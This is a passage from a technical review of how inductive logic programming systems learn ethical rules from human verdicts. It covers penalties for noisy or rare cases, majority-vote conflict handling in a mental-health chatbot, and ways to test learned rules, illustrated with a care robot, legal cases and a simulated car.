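notify :- serious_harm, not wears_glasses.
```

With a penalty of 2 per case, this rule scores 3 and beats the correct rule, which scores 4. The score measures how briefly a program can describe the contradiction, and accidental contradictions sometimes have short descriptions. FOLD, by Shakerin and colleagues, could make the same mistake. A better measure of simplicity may not help much either, since on noisy data the system in *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* only matched the length-based system it was compared with.

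One old safeguard is to require a second case. Law and colleagues describe a 1991 system by Raymond Mooney and Dirk Ourston that changed a theory only if the change accounted for more than one additional example. Law and colleagues object that in a large enough dataset, two errors may happen to call for the same change. Another problem in ethics is that a second resident with a written refusal might not arrive for years, and the robot would override the first resident's wishes in the meantime.

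### Setting penalties when a rare case matters most

Law and colleagues faced the problem of rare cases in CAVIAR, a set of annotated video data. ILASP3 had to learn when two people start and stop meeting from 24,530 pairs of consecutive time points, and the group of people meeting changed in only 22 of these pairs. With a penalty of 1 for every example, ILASP3 would probably have learned nothing, because the empty hypothesis would have been penalized only for those 22, while any realistic set of rules would have been penalized for its length and some false alarms. Law and colleagues therefore raised the penalty for the 22 examples to 100. About 83% of the learned rules' detections were correct, and the rules found about 85% of the events.

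They could do this because they knew in advance which examples mattered. In ethics that is often what people hope to learn from the verdicts. An automatic alternative, which Law and colleagues used in the tasks with up to 90% wrong labels, is to weight each class by the size of the other:

penalty of a positive case = 100 × (number of negative cases / number of all cases)

and the reverse for negative cases. This protects a rare verdict, but a written refusal is a rare reason for what may be a very common verdict. Say the file contains ten cases with the verdict "notify", 500 harmless ones with "do not notify", and one case where the resident refused. Each "do not notify" case then has a penalty of 100 × 10/511, or about 2. With a separate exception clause, ILASP would ignore the refusal again.

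Parac and colleagues describe a similar problem with frequency when using ILASP to help an agent learn the structure of a task from unreliable sensors. The more often a sequence of events appears in their samples, the higher its penalty. They warn that infrequent sequences get low penalties, "risking the loss of valid but rare behaviours", so they add examples generated from the model the agent is already using. A care home could do something similar by generating cases from rules its ethicists have approved and including them whenever it retrains the robot. This would protect old exceptions, along with any mistakes in the approved rules.

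*World2Rules* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its system for learning aviation safety rules deletes rules with little support, because these tend to come from errors in the data. Like the clean-up step for FOLD, this filter could delete an exception that rests on a single case.

A programmer can also make one kind of error more expensive than the other. *HyDI* (2026), about a system that combines rule learning with neural networks, uses this cost:

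cost(h) = size(h) + α × false negatives + β × false positives

For the care robot, a false negative is a missed call to the doctor and a false positive is a needless one. Setting α much higher than β, which seems cautious, makes the robot slower to learn that it should respect a written refusal, because an exception for refusals prevents needless calls at the risk of missing some necessary ones.

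These difficulties arise because a single penalty has to reflect both how confident people are that a verdict is correct and how bad it would be for the robot to get the case wrong. Both factors often call for a similar penalty. But a judge who is unsure about a life-or-death case has reason to set a high penalty, because a mistake would be serious, and also reason to set a low one, because the verdict may be wrong.

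It would be better to use finite penalties to find the doubtful cases and then ask the judge about them. Once ILASP has chosen a hypothesis, the programmer can easily list the cases that the hypothesis gets wrong. In the example with one refusal, the list has one entry. If the judge confirms the verdict, the programmer can remove the penalty. ILASP treats a missing penalty as infinite, so it must then find an exception. If the judge says the verdict was a mistake, the programmer can delete the case. If the judge gives a reason that is missing from the record, the programmer can add it. New exceptions based on a single case also need checking, because one case can easily produce an exception by accident.

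A program can mark which exceptions it has learned. *XAI-LAW* marks each rule learned from past judgments, so users can see whether an outcome rests on the Italian criminal code alone or also on earlier decisions, which are only suggestions in Italy. A care robot's program could mark exceptions that no ethicist has approved yet.

### A chatbot that counts verdicts

*Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts* (Wang, Li and Bao, 2024) deals with contradictory verdicts in a system designed for ethics, a chatbot that gives teenagers advice about mental health. The chatbot learns from people's suggestions, some of which may be malicious. Wang, Li and Bao started from ILED, which fails when two people give opposite advice about the same message. The recorded facts are identical, so ILED has no condition to add to its rule, and it must fit every case because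 it cannot discard any.

Their system, ICILP/R*, can discard both cases and rules. It detects a conflict when two rules come from kernel rules with the same body, which means that people gave different advice on the same recorded facts. It then scores each kernel rule:

score = number of supporting cases − number of conflicting cases

If two people advise restraint and one advises encouragement, the two rules score 1 and −1, and the system drops the rule advising encouragement, along with the case it came from. The system compares scores when new cases contradict an existing rule, when cases in the same batch contradict each other, and when a new rule contradicts cases from earlier batches. Within a batch, it removes a rule only if its score is below 0, so tied rules stay. It removes a new rule that conflicts with earlier cases if the rule's score is 0 or lower.

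This is a majority vote, and the score doesn't show how close the vote was. A rule with one supporter and no opponents scores 1, and so does a rule with 500 supporters and 499 opponents. The first rule may just be new. The second concerns a question on which people are deeply divided, and a chatbot should probably not settle it by one vote.

The system also decides what counts as a conflict only from the recorded facts. If a contradicting case contains a distinguishing fact that is allowed in the rule, the system can refine the rule as ILED would, even if the verdict was a mistake. If the reason for a genuine exception is missing from the record, the system follows the majority verdict instead. Unlike ILASP, the system needs no penalties, and Wang and colleagues present it as an advantage that nobody has to intervene, though this is doubtful for ethical verdicts.

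In their demonstration, a teenager writes, "I am so sad, I want to die." A language parser turns this into the facts `sad` and `want_to_die`, and people suggest either restraint or encouragement. The system keeps this rule:

```
decision(restraint,X1) :- want_to_die(X1), input(X1).
```

It keeps the rule because restraint has the higher score. Wang and colleagues then compare the result with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot from injuring a human or letting one come to harm through inaction. The rule passes this comparison, and they conclude that it is ethical and that their framework works.

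But Asimov's laws played no part in the learning. Had three malicious users outvoted two careful ones, the same procedure would have kept the rule that encourages suicide, and only the later check would have exposed it. A programmer who wants to prevent this can put a constraint in the background knowledge:

```
:- decision(encouragement,X), want_to_die(X).
```

No answer set can now contain that advice, whatever the vote. But someone has to think of the danger beforehand, so the chatbot's good behaviour in this case comes from a person and not from what it learned. The demonstration involves a single message and two possible answers, so it shows little beyond the system's ability to count votes.

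The numerical experiments are larger but have nothing to do with ethics. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 examples from CAVIAR, the video data that Law and colleagues also used, and replaced a small proportion of the labels, such as "meeting" or "fighting", with others. They trained the system on 90% of the examples and tested it on the rest. The F1 scores are averages over the different labels:

| Inconsistent examples | Expected number in 1,000 | F1 in training | F1 in testing |
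|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.984 | 0.933 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 0.896 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.836 | 0.664 |

ICILP/R* did much better than two simpler repairs of ILED, one that discards the whole current batch when a conflict occurs and one that stops learning after a set number of conflicts. With 0.1% of examples inconsistent, it beat the first by nearly 20 percentage points. Still, a drop from 0.933 to 0.732 is surprisingly large when the expected number of wrong labels only rises from one to two. Perhaps a few errors on a rare label had a large effect on the average, since there were only about 100 test examples. These results are not evidence that the system could handle ethical disagreement between people, which may put far more than 1% of verdicts in conflict.

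On the full video data, ICILP/R* scored 0.85, slightly above ILASP3's 0.842 and below FastLAS. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because Wang and colleagues took the other systems' scores from earlier papers and excluded some of their own test results after judging the test data inconsistent.

They acknowledge that rules learned in this way "tend to be agreed on by most populations" and suggest separate sets of rules for regions with different ethical standards. Separate rules would stop one region from outvoting another, but they would not help a minority within a region.

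### Giving better arguments more weight

Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, try to replace popularity with the quality of people's reasoning. They used 600 disputed posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's official verdict is that of the most upvoted comment. In their system, a language model, GPT-5.1, reads each comment and records whether it attributes harm, intent, empathy or an apology to the person who posted. It also rates the comment's reasoning on five scales from 1 to 5. For claims about harm and intent, the comment's weight is

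weight = (justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias

so it can range from 2 to 50. A solver then chooses the answers about harm, intent, empathy and apology that contradict the least total weight, and hand-written rules turn those answers into a verdict.

The results differed from the forum's official verdicts 62% of the time, and human evaluators agreed with the system in 86% of cases. However, nothing in the published algorithm connects the four answers, so the solver takes a weighted vote on each one and picks the side with more total weight. Munir and colleagues say that one expert with a weight of 50 would prevail over ten trolls with a weight of 5 each, but the two sides would tie at 50, and adding one more troll would outweigh the expert.

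A programmer could use weights like these as penalties in ILASP. A carefully argued verdict with a penalty of 50 would be enough to create an exception for written refusals, while a bare click with a penalty of 2 might not be. The ratings would largely determine which contradictions count as exceptions, and a malicious user who argues well could also get a high rating.

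## Testing the learned rules

After a set of rules has been learned, someone has to decide whether the robot should use them. The medicine rules fit all five cases they were learned from, but this is no evidence that the robot will treat the next resident correctly, because ILASP searched for rules that fit those cases.

### Leaving out one case at a time

The cheapest check is to leave out one case, relearn the rules from the others and see whether the new rules get the omitted case right. Here are the five cases again:

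| Case | Recorded facts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | serious harm | notify |
| 2 | none | do not notify |
| 3 | serious harm, refusal | do not notify |
| 4 | serious harm, refusal, pressure | notify |
| 5 | refusal, pressure | do not notify |

Without case 1, only case 4 has the verdict "notify", and the learner needs a rule that covers it and none of the other three. A single condition won't do. Harm also covers case 3, pressure also covers case 5, and a refusal covers both. The shortest rule that works has two conditions:

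```
notify :- serious_harm, pressured.
```

Under this rule, the robot calls the doctor only about residents who were under pressure. The resident in case 1 is in serious danger and has signed nothing, but the robot does not call.

Without case 2, both of the remaining "do not notify" cases involve a written refusal, so the learner can use the absence of a refusal as a reason to call:

```
notify :- not advance_refusal.
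notify :- serious_harm, pressured.
```

The first rule covers case 1 and the second covers case 4. This program gets case 2 wrong, because the robot now calls about every skipped vitamin pill unless the resident has signed a refusal.

Leaving out any of the other three cases also leads to a wrong answer, so the score is 0 out of 5. This happens because each case is the only evidence for some distinction. Case 3, for example, is the only evidence that a written refusal matters, and case 4 is the only evidence that pressure cancels such a refusal.

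This result follows from the preference for short programs. The shortest program that fits all five cases has six literals. A program learned from four cases that also got the fifth right would fit all five, so it would need at least six literals. The five relearned programs have 3, 5, 2, 3 and 5 literals, so each must get its omitted case wrong.

A low score therefore shows that the file has no redundant cases. If someone entered each medicine case twice, the score would rise to 10 out of 10 without any new information, so a high score may only show repetition. The insulin rule gets 6 out of 6 because its cases repeat. Apart from names and times, three cases have an owner on record as not diabetic, and the other three have an owner with nothing on record. If the test leaves out all three cases of one kind together, the remaining cases all have the same verdict, and the learner gets the omitted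 ones wrong. A fair test has to leave out every case with the same relevant facts at once.

The score also depends on the language bias. If the programmer restricts refusals and pressure to a separate exception clause, the main rule can mention only harm and the exception, so the learner gets cases 2 and 5 right. The score rises to 2 out of 5 with the same verdicts, so the improvement comes from the programmer's restriction.

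### Fresh cases and outside judges

The next check uses new cases, with verdicts from people who had no part in the training. Three yes-or-no facts have eight combinations, and the medicine file covers five. The missing ones are a written refusal alone, pressure alone, and serious harm with pressure but no written refusal. Under the learned rules, the robot notifies the doctor only in the last case. Eight policies fit the training verdicts, because those verdicts leave all three cases open, and an outside judge might well prefer a different policy from the learned one. For example, someone who thinks a doctor should always hear about pressure on a resident would want the robot to notify the doctor when there is pressure alone.

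Once a judge has decided all eight combinations, the predicates can't describe any new case to test. Later cases should therefore come from people who haven't seen the predicates and who write in ordinary language. *Morality is Contextual* (2025), a study of how people judge moral violations, uses actions that each break one of three rules, against killing, breaking the law and deceiving. It presents ten variants of each action, 60 scenarios in all, with circumstances chosen to elicit a range of judgments. A test of the care robot could similarly vary the circumstances in which a patient refuses medicine.

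A perfect score is stronger evidence that the rules are accurate when there are more test cases. Rules that are wrong 45% of the time have a 5% chance of getting all five of five new cases right. With 60 new cases, rules that are wrong only 5% of the time have about the same chance of a perfect score.

Learned rules can fail on new cases in two ways. If they give the wrong verdict on a new combination of facts, the learner can add the case to its examples and relearn the rules. But if two new cases have the same recorded facts and opposite verdicts, relearning won't help, because either the vocabulary can't express the difference the judge noticed or one of the verdicts is a mistake.

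Anderson and Anderson ran the best-known test of this kind, which they called an Ethical Turing Test, on GenEth. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice dilemmas about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving, and compared their answers with GenEth's. The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of 140 answers (88%).

One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with GenEth every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the dilemmas were also training cases. Anderson and Anderson give no separate rate for the 11 new ones, but based on the totals, the outside ethicists' agreement on these could be as low as 61%. Two of the new dilemmas were about driving, and both were milder versions of training cases. In one, the driver is slightly over the speed limit instead of far over it, and in the other,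 there is a bale of hay ahead but no vehicle close behind.

Anderson and Anderson emphasise that a majority of the ethicists agreed with GenEth's answer on every dilemma. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 dilemmas, with no more than two on any one, so five dilemmas must have had one dissenter and six must have had two. The project's ethicist never dissented, so the four outside ethicists split evenly on those six, and the majority depended on the person who had helped to build the system.

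They also expect agreement to rise if they reword the questions to reflect the relevant ethical features "more pointedly". The rewording probably would raise agreement, but it would also make the test easier, because an ethicist who reads a question phrased in GenEth's terms has less chance to notice what GenEth leaves out.

Even so, this is real evidence, because four people who had not trained the system agreed with most of its answers. Few other projects in this field have checked their systems' answers with anyone.

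### Deleting a fact

Case files are never complete, so it is worth knowing what the rules do when a fact is missing. The check is to take a case, delete one recorded fact and run the solver again. The five medicine cases contain eight recorded facts, and deleting four of them changes the verdict:

| Case | Deleted fact | Verdict before | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | serious harm | notify | do not notify |
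| 3 | refusal | do not notify | notify |
| 4 | serious harm | notify | do not notify |
| 4 | pressure | notify | do not notify |

In three of the four cases, a careless record leaves a resident in danger without a doctor, while in the other it leads to a needless call. The rules fail this check when a gap in the record produces the more dangerous verdict and nobody finds out. The insulin rule passes when the health record is missing, because the robot leaves the insulin where it is. The medicine rules need a change, such as having the robot ask a nurse when nobody has recorded whether the resident was under pressure.

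*Automated inference of rules with exception from past legal cases using ASP* (Athakravi, Law and colleagues, 2015) presents a method that turns decided cases into nested exceptions. It starts with a default judgment for a case with no facts. A later case overturns an earlier one if it has the opposite outcome and contains all the earlier case's facts plus others. The additional facts become the conditions of the exception.

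In their example, the question is whether a seller has deprived a buyer of what the contract promised. By default the answer is no. In one case the goods arrived on time but damaged, and the answer was yes. In another the same was true, but the damage was repairable, the buyer set a time for the repair, and the seller met it, so the answer was no again. With the names written out, the method produces this program:

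```
-deprived :- not ab0.
ab0 :- on_time, damaged, not ab1.
ab1 :- repairable, repair_time_set, repaired_in_time.
```

Athakravi and colleagues then test a new case in which the buyer set a deadline for the repair but the file has no record that the seller met it. The program concludes that the buyer was deprived, which is sensible if the seller missed the deadline but less so if the seller met it and a clerk forgot to record the repair.

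Other deletions give stranger results. If `on_time` is removed from the case with the damaged goods, the program concludes that the buyer was not deprived. A seller who delivers damaged goods late is therefore better off than one who delivers them on time. This happens because the method made punctual delivery a condition of the exception, although it had nothing to do with the outcome. Removing `repairable` from the case with the successful repair makes the program find against the seller, even though a successful repair proves that the damage was repairable. Both problems are easy to fix once someone notices them.

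Athakravi and colleagues claim that their approach covers every possible case and makes a definite prediction for each. This is true, but the late delivery shows why it isn't enough. They also prove that the program gives the default judgment exactly when their definition of a predicted judgment does, which rules out errors in the translation from cases to rules. They evaluated the method by its running time, but did not test whether a court would agree with its judgments. They left inconsistent cases for later work.

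*XAI-LAW*, the tool for the Italian criminal code, includes a similar check. It uses only some of the facts of a decided case and tests whether other outcomes become possible. If they do, the program may lack an exception.

Deleting part of a record shows only what the program does, so someone still has to judge what it should do. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a test set for language models that offers a pattern for this. One part of the ETHICS benchmark groups sentences that differ only in the reason they give. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. A person gave each sentence its own verdict. For the care robot, a person should likewise judge each shortened record, knowing that it may be incomplete.

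### Counting the cases behind each exception

Some parts of a program rest on much less evidence than others. To find them, remove one condition at a time and count how many training verdicts the program then gets wrong:

| Program | Condition removed | Verdicts that go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | `not notdiabetic` | 3 |
| Medicine, nested version | `serious_harm` | 2 |
| Medicine, nested version | `not ab` | 1 |
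| Medicine, nested version | `not pressured` | 1 |
| Advertising claims | `notverifiedcertificate` | 1 |
| Advertising claims | `claim` | 1 |
| Irrelevant slogans | `sensitiveSlogan` | 0 |
| Irrelevant slogans | `not relevant` | 0 |

A count of zero is the clearest failure, because the cases then give no reason to keep the condition.

If a condition has a count of one, a single mistaken click could have produced it. The condition may still be right, as with the written refusal, which has a count of one but which most people would want the robot to respect. A count of one is a reason to look for more cases. If real cases are too rare, someone can invent a second resident who has refused in writing, change the irrelevant details and ask another judge.

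High counts can also mislead. Robin gave all the verdicts on insulin, so the three cases behind `not notdiabetic` represent one person's opinion. Counting judges as well as cases would be better.

### Showing the rules to experts

Supporters of rule learning often argue that people can read the learned rules. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) argues that default rules learned by FOLD make it easy to see what the system has learned and to correct obvious mistakes.

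*XAI-LAW* describes asking ChatGPT to encode a legal concept that helps distinguish robbery from theft by snatching: how tightly an object is attached to the victim's body. In the resulting rules, an object is tightly attached if the thief has established control over it, and the thief has established control if the object is attached at all. The rules are valid ASP, so a solver would run them without reporting an error. The developers knew what the law meant, saw that the encoding was wrong and wrote their own after discussions with legal experts.

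But less obvious mistakes are hard to see, and a reviewer who approves a rule may not have understood it. An English explanation won't necessarily help. *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes a system that learns logic programs and has language models explain them. The researchers tested the explanations on people and concluded that the explanations weren't enough for "ultra-strong" learning, in which a program teaches people what it has learned so that they do better themselves.

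A better review would give the experts the rules and some new cases, and ask them to predict the program's verdicts before seeing them. If they predict wrongly, they have approved rules they don't understand. Experts who correctly predict a verdict but disagree with it have found a fault in the rules.

Experts also disagree with each other. Italy's highest court classed neck pain as an illness in 2008, but a court in Bari treated it as mere pain in 2022. One legal principle gives priority to the higher court and another to the later ruling, so *XAI-LAW* flags a contradiction instead of choosing between the rulings.

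*fEDM+* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2026) describes a two-stage test that allows for disagreement among stakeholders. Experts wrote the paper's medical rules by hand in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The first stage checks the rules for four structural faults: gaps, contradictions, circularity and redundancy. The second compares the program's decisions with those of several stakeholders, each with their own ranking of ethical principles and tolerance for risk. The program passes if, for every possible input, its decision is close enough to what at least one stakeholder expects.

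Separating structural faults from moral disagreement is a good idea, and learned rules could go through the same two stages. But the test is too easy to pass. A program could decide one case as the patient would and the next as the hospital would, and pass even if neither would accept its decisions as a whole. Adding a stakeholder can only make passing easier. The separate scores the method produces for each stakeholder are more useful than the overall result.

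### A car that drives by learned rules

Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, tested learned rules by letting them drive. The researchers, from the University of Verona and the Spanish institute IIIA-CSIC, began with a simulated car that had learned from rewards. Its training put the safety of pedestrians ahead of the safety of passengers and of reaching the destination. They recorded about 36,000 runs, turned them into 4,000 examples and had ILASP look for rules that explained the car's choices. With shorter names, it learned these:

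```
fast(D) :- goal(D,G), G > 1, pedestrian(D,P), P > 2.
slow(D) :- goal(D,G), G < 2, pedestrian(D,P), P > 0.
slow(D) :- goal(D,G), G > 2, not pedestrian(D,P), distance(P).
```

D is a direction, G is the distance to the goal, and P is a distance at which there may be a pedestrian. The rules account for about 70% of the examples. Veronese and colleagues then had a second car follow the rules in 1,000 random scenarios. If no rule applied, the car moved slowly.

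| Average per scenario | Original car | Car with learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the goal | 5.325 | 4.175 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 0.077 | 0.07 |
| Collisions with obstacles | 0 | 0.33 |

They conclude that the car with the learned rules performs slightly better than the original car, but only by excluding collisions during the default move. The car makes that move when the rules produce no answer, so those collisions result from gaps in the rules and should count. The difference in pedestrian collisions is also small enough to be due to chance. The original car never hit an obstacle, whereas the car with the learned rules did so about once every three scenarios. If the percentages beside these figures are the shares of collisions that happened during the default move, excluding those collisions still leaves about 0.07 obstacle collisions per scenario.

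A careful reader could have predicted this result from the rules. ILASP could have used the positions of obstacles, but none of the three rules includes them. The rules still account for pedestrians' safety but mostly leave out passengers' safety.

The third rule has a subtler problem. It looks like a default with an exception, under which the car proceeds slowly unless there is a pedestrian ahead. But in ASP, the condition `not pedestrian(D,P), distance(P)` holds if there is any distance at all without a pedestrian. Somebody standing directly in front of the car doesn't block the rule, because nobody is standing one cell further on. An exception that works needs an extra predicate:

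```
blocked(D) :- pedestrian(D,P).
slow(D) :- goal(D,G), G > 2, not blocked(D).
```

The first rule has a similar fault. It permits the car to drive fast when one pedestrian is three cells ahead, and it still does so when a second pedestrian is one cell ahead, because the rule contains no `not`. Adding facts is therefore as useful a check as deleting them. Veronese and colleagues discuss the safety of only the second rule and leave fuller use of ASP's non-monotonic features for later.

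The standard was the behaviour of the original car, which hit pedestrians at about the same rate. The study is a good test of whether short rules can replace a trained policy, but it provides no evidence about learning from ethical verdicts, because no person judged any of the examples.

### Which studies used new ethical cases

A held-out case is one that the learner did not see, with a verdict from a person. Among the systems that learn rules, GenEth is the only one here with held-out ethical cases:

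| Work | What the researchers measured | Held-out ethical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service rules, 2019 | running times | none |
| Advertising-claims rules, 2020 | revision of a rule over five cases | none |
| Care-home rules, 2022 | fit to the training cases | none |
| Wang and colleagues' chatbot, 2024 | one message, and F1 on video data | none |
| Veronese and colleagues | fit to the examples, and simulated collisions | none |
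| Athakravi and colleagues | running times, and a proof | none (legal cases) |
| *XAI-LAW* | running times | none (legal cases) |
| Anderson and Anderson | agreement with five ethicists | 11 of 28 dilemmas |

*XAI-LAW* encodes about 22 real judgments for most groups of crimes and 70 for the largest. A few could have been withheld from ILASP to compare its predictions with the courts' decisions, but for the learned rules the paper reports only how long the learning took. Such a test might not have shown much anyway. For theft and robbery, ILASP chose from just 11 possible rules, some of which people had written out in full.

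*Towards practical ethics for AI*, the 2026 review by Dyoub and colleagues, uses medical case studies to illustrate its proposed framework. The abstract reports no test of the rules on new patients or against outside judges.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to combine a language model with learned ASP rules on ethical cases. Borroto and colleagues come closest technically, but their system answers questions about simple stories. Munir and colleagues asked people to evaluate their Reddit system, whose final rules were written by hand. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) combines language models with formal rules for legal reasoning, but a model writes those rules from the text of a statute rather than learning them from cases.

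There is far more research on language models alone. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of these models, and warn that existing tests mainly check whether a model matches human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. The same criticism would apply to learned rules if they only had to pass GenEth's kind of test, which is a reason to delete facts and read the rules as well.

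Ethicists are expensive to hire for a large test, but using a language model's verdicts instead is risky. *Confidently Wrong* found in its benchmark that models fail on chains of exceptions, where a rule has an exception that another exception can override. The refusal signed under pressure has this structure, so a model's verdicts would be least reliable on the cases that most need checking.

A combined system needs a test that starts from an ordinary written report, such as a nurse's note about a refused medicine. The language model extracts the facts, the solver applies the learned rules, and an outside judge who has read only the note gives a verdict for comparison. The researchers should also run the solver on facts that a person extracted from the same note. If the system is wrong only with the model's facts, the error comes from the model's extraction. If it is wrong with both sets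 of facts, the error comes from the rules or the vocabulary.
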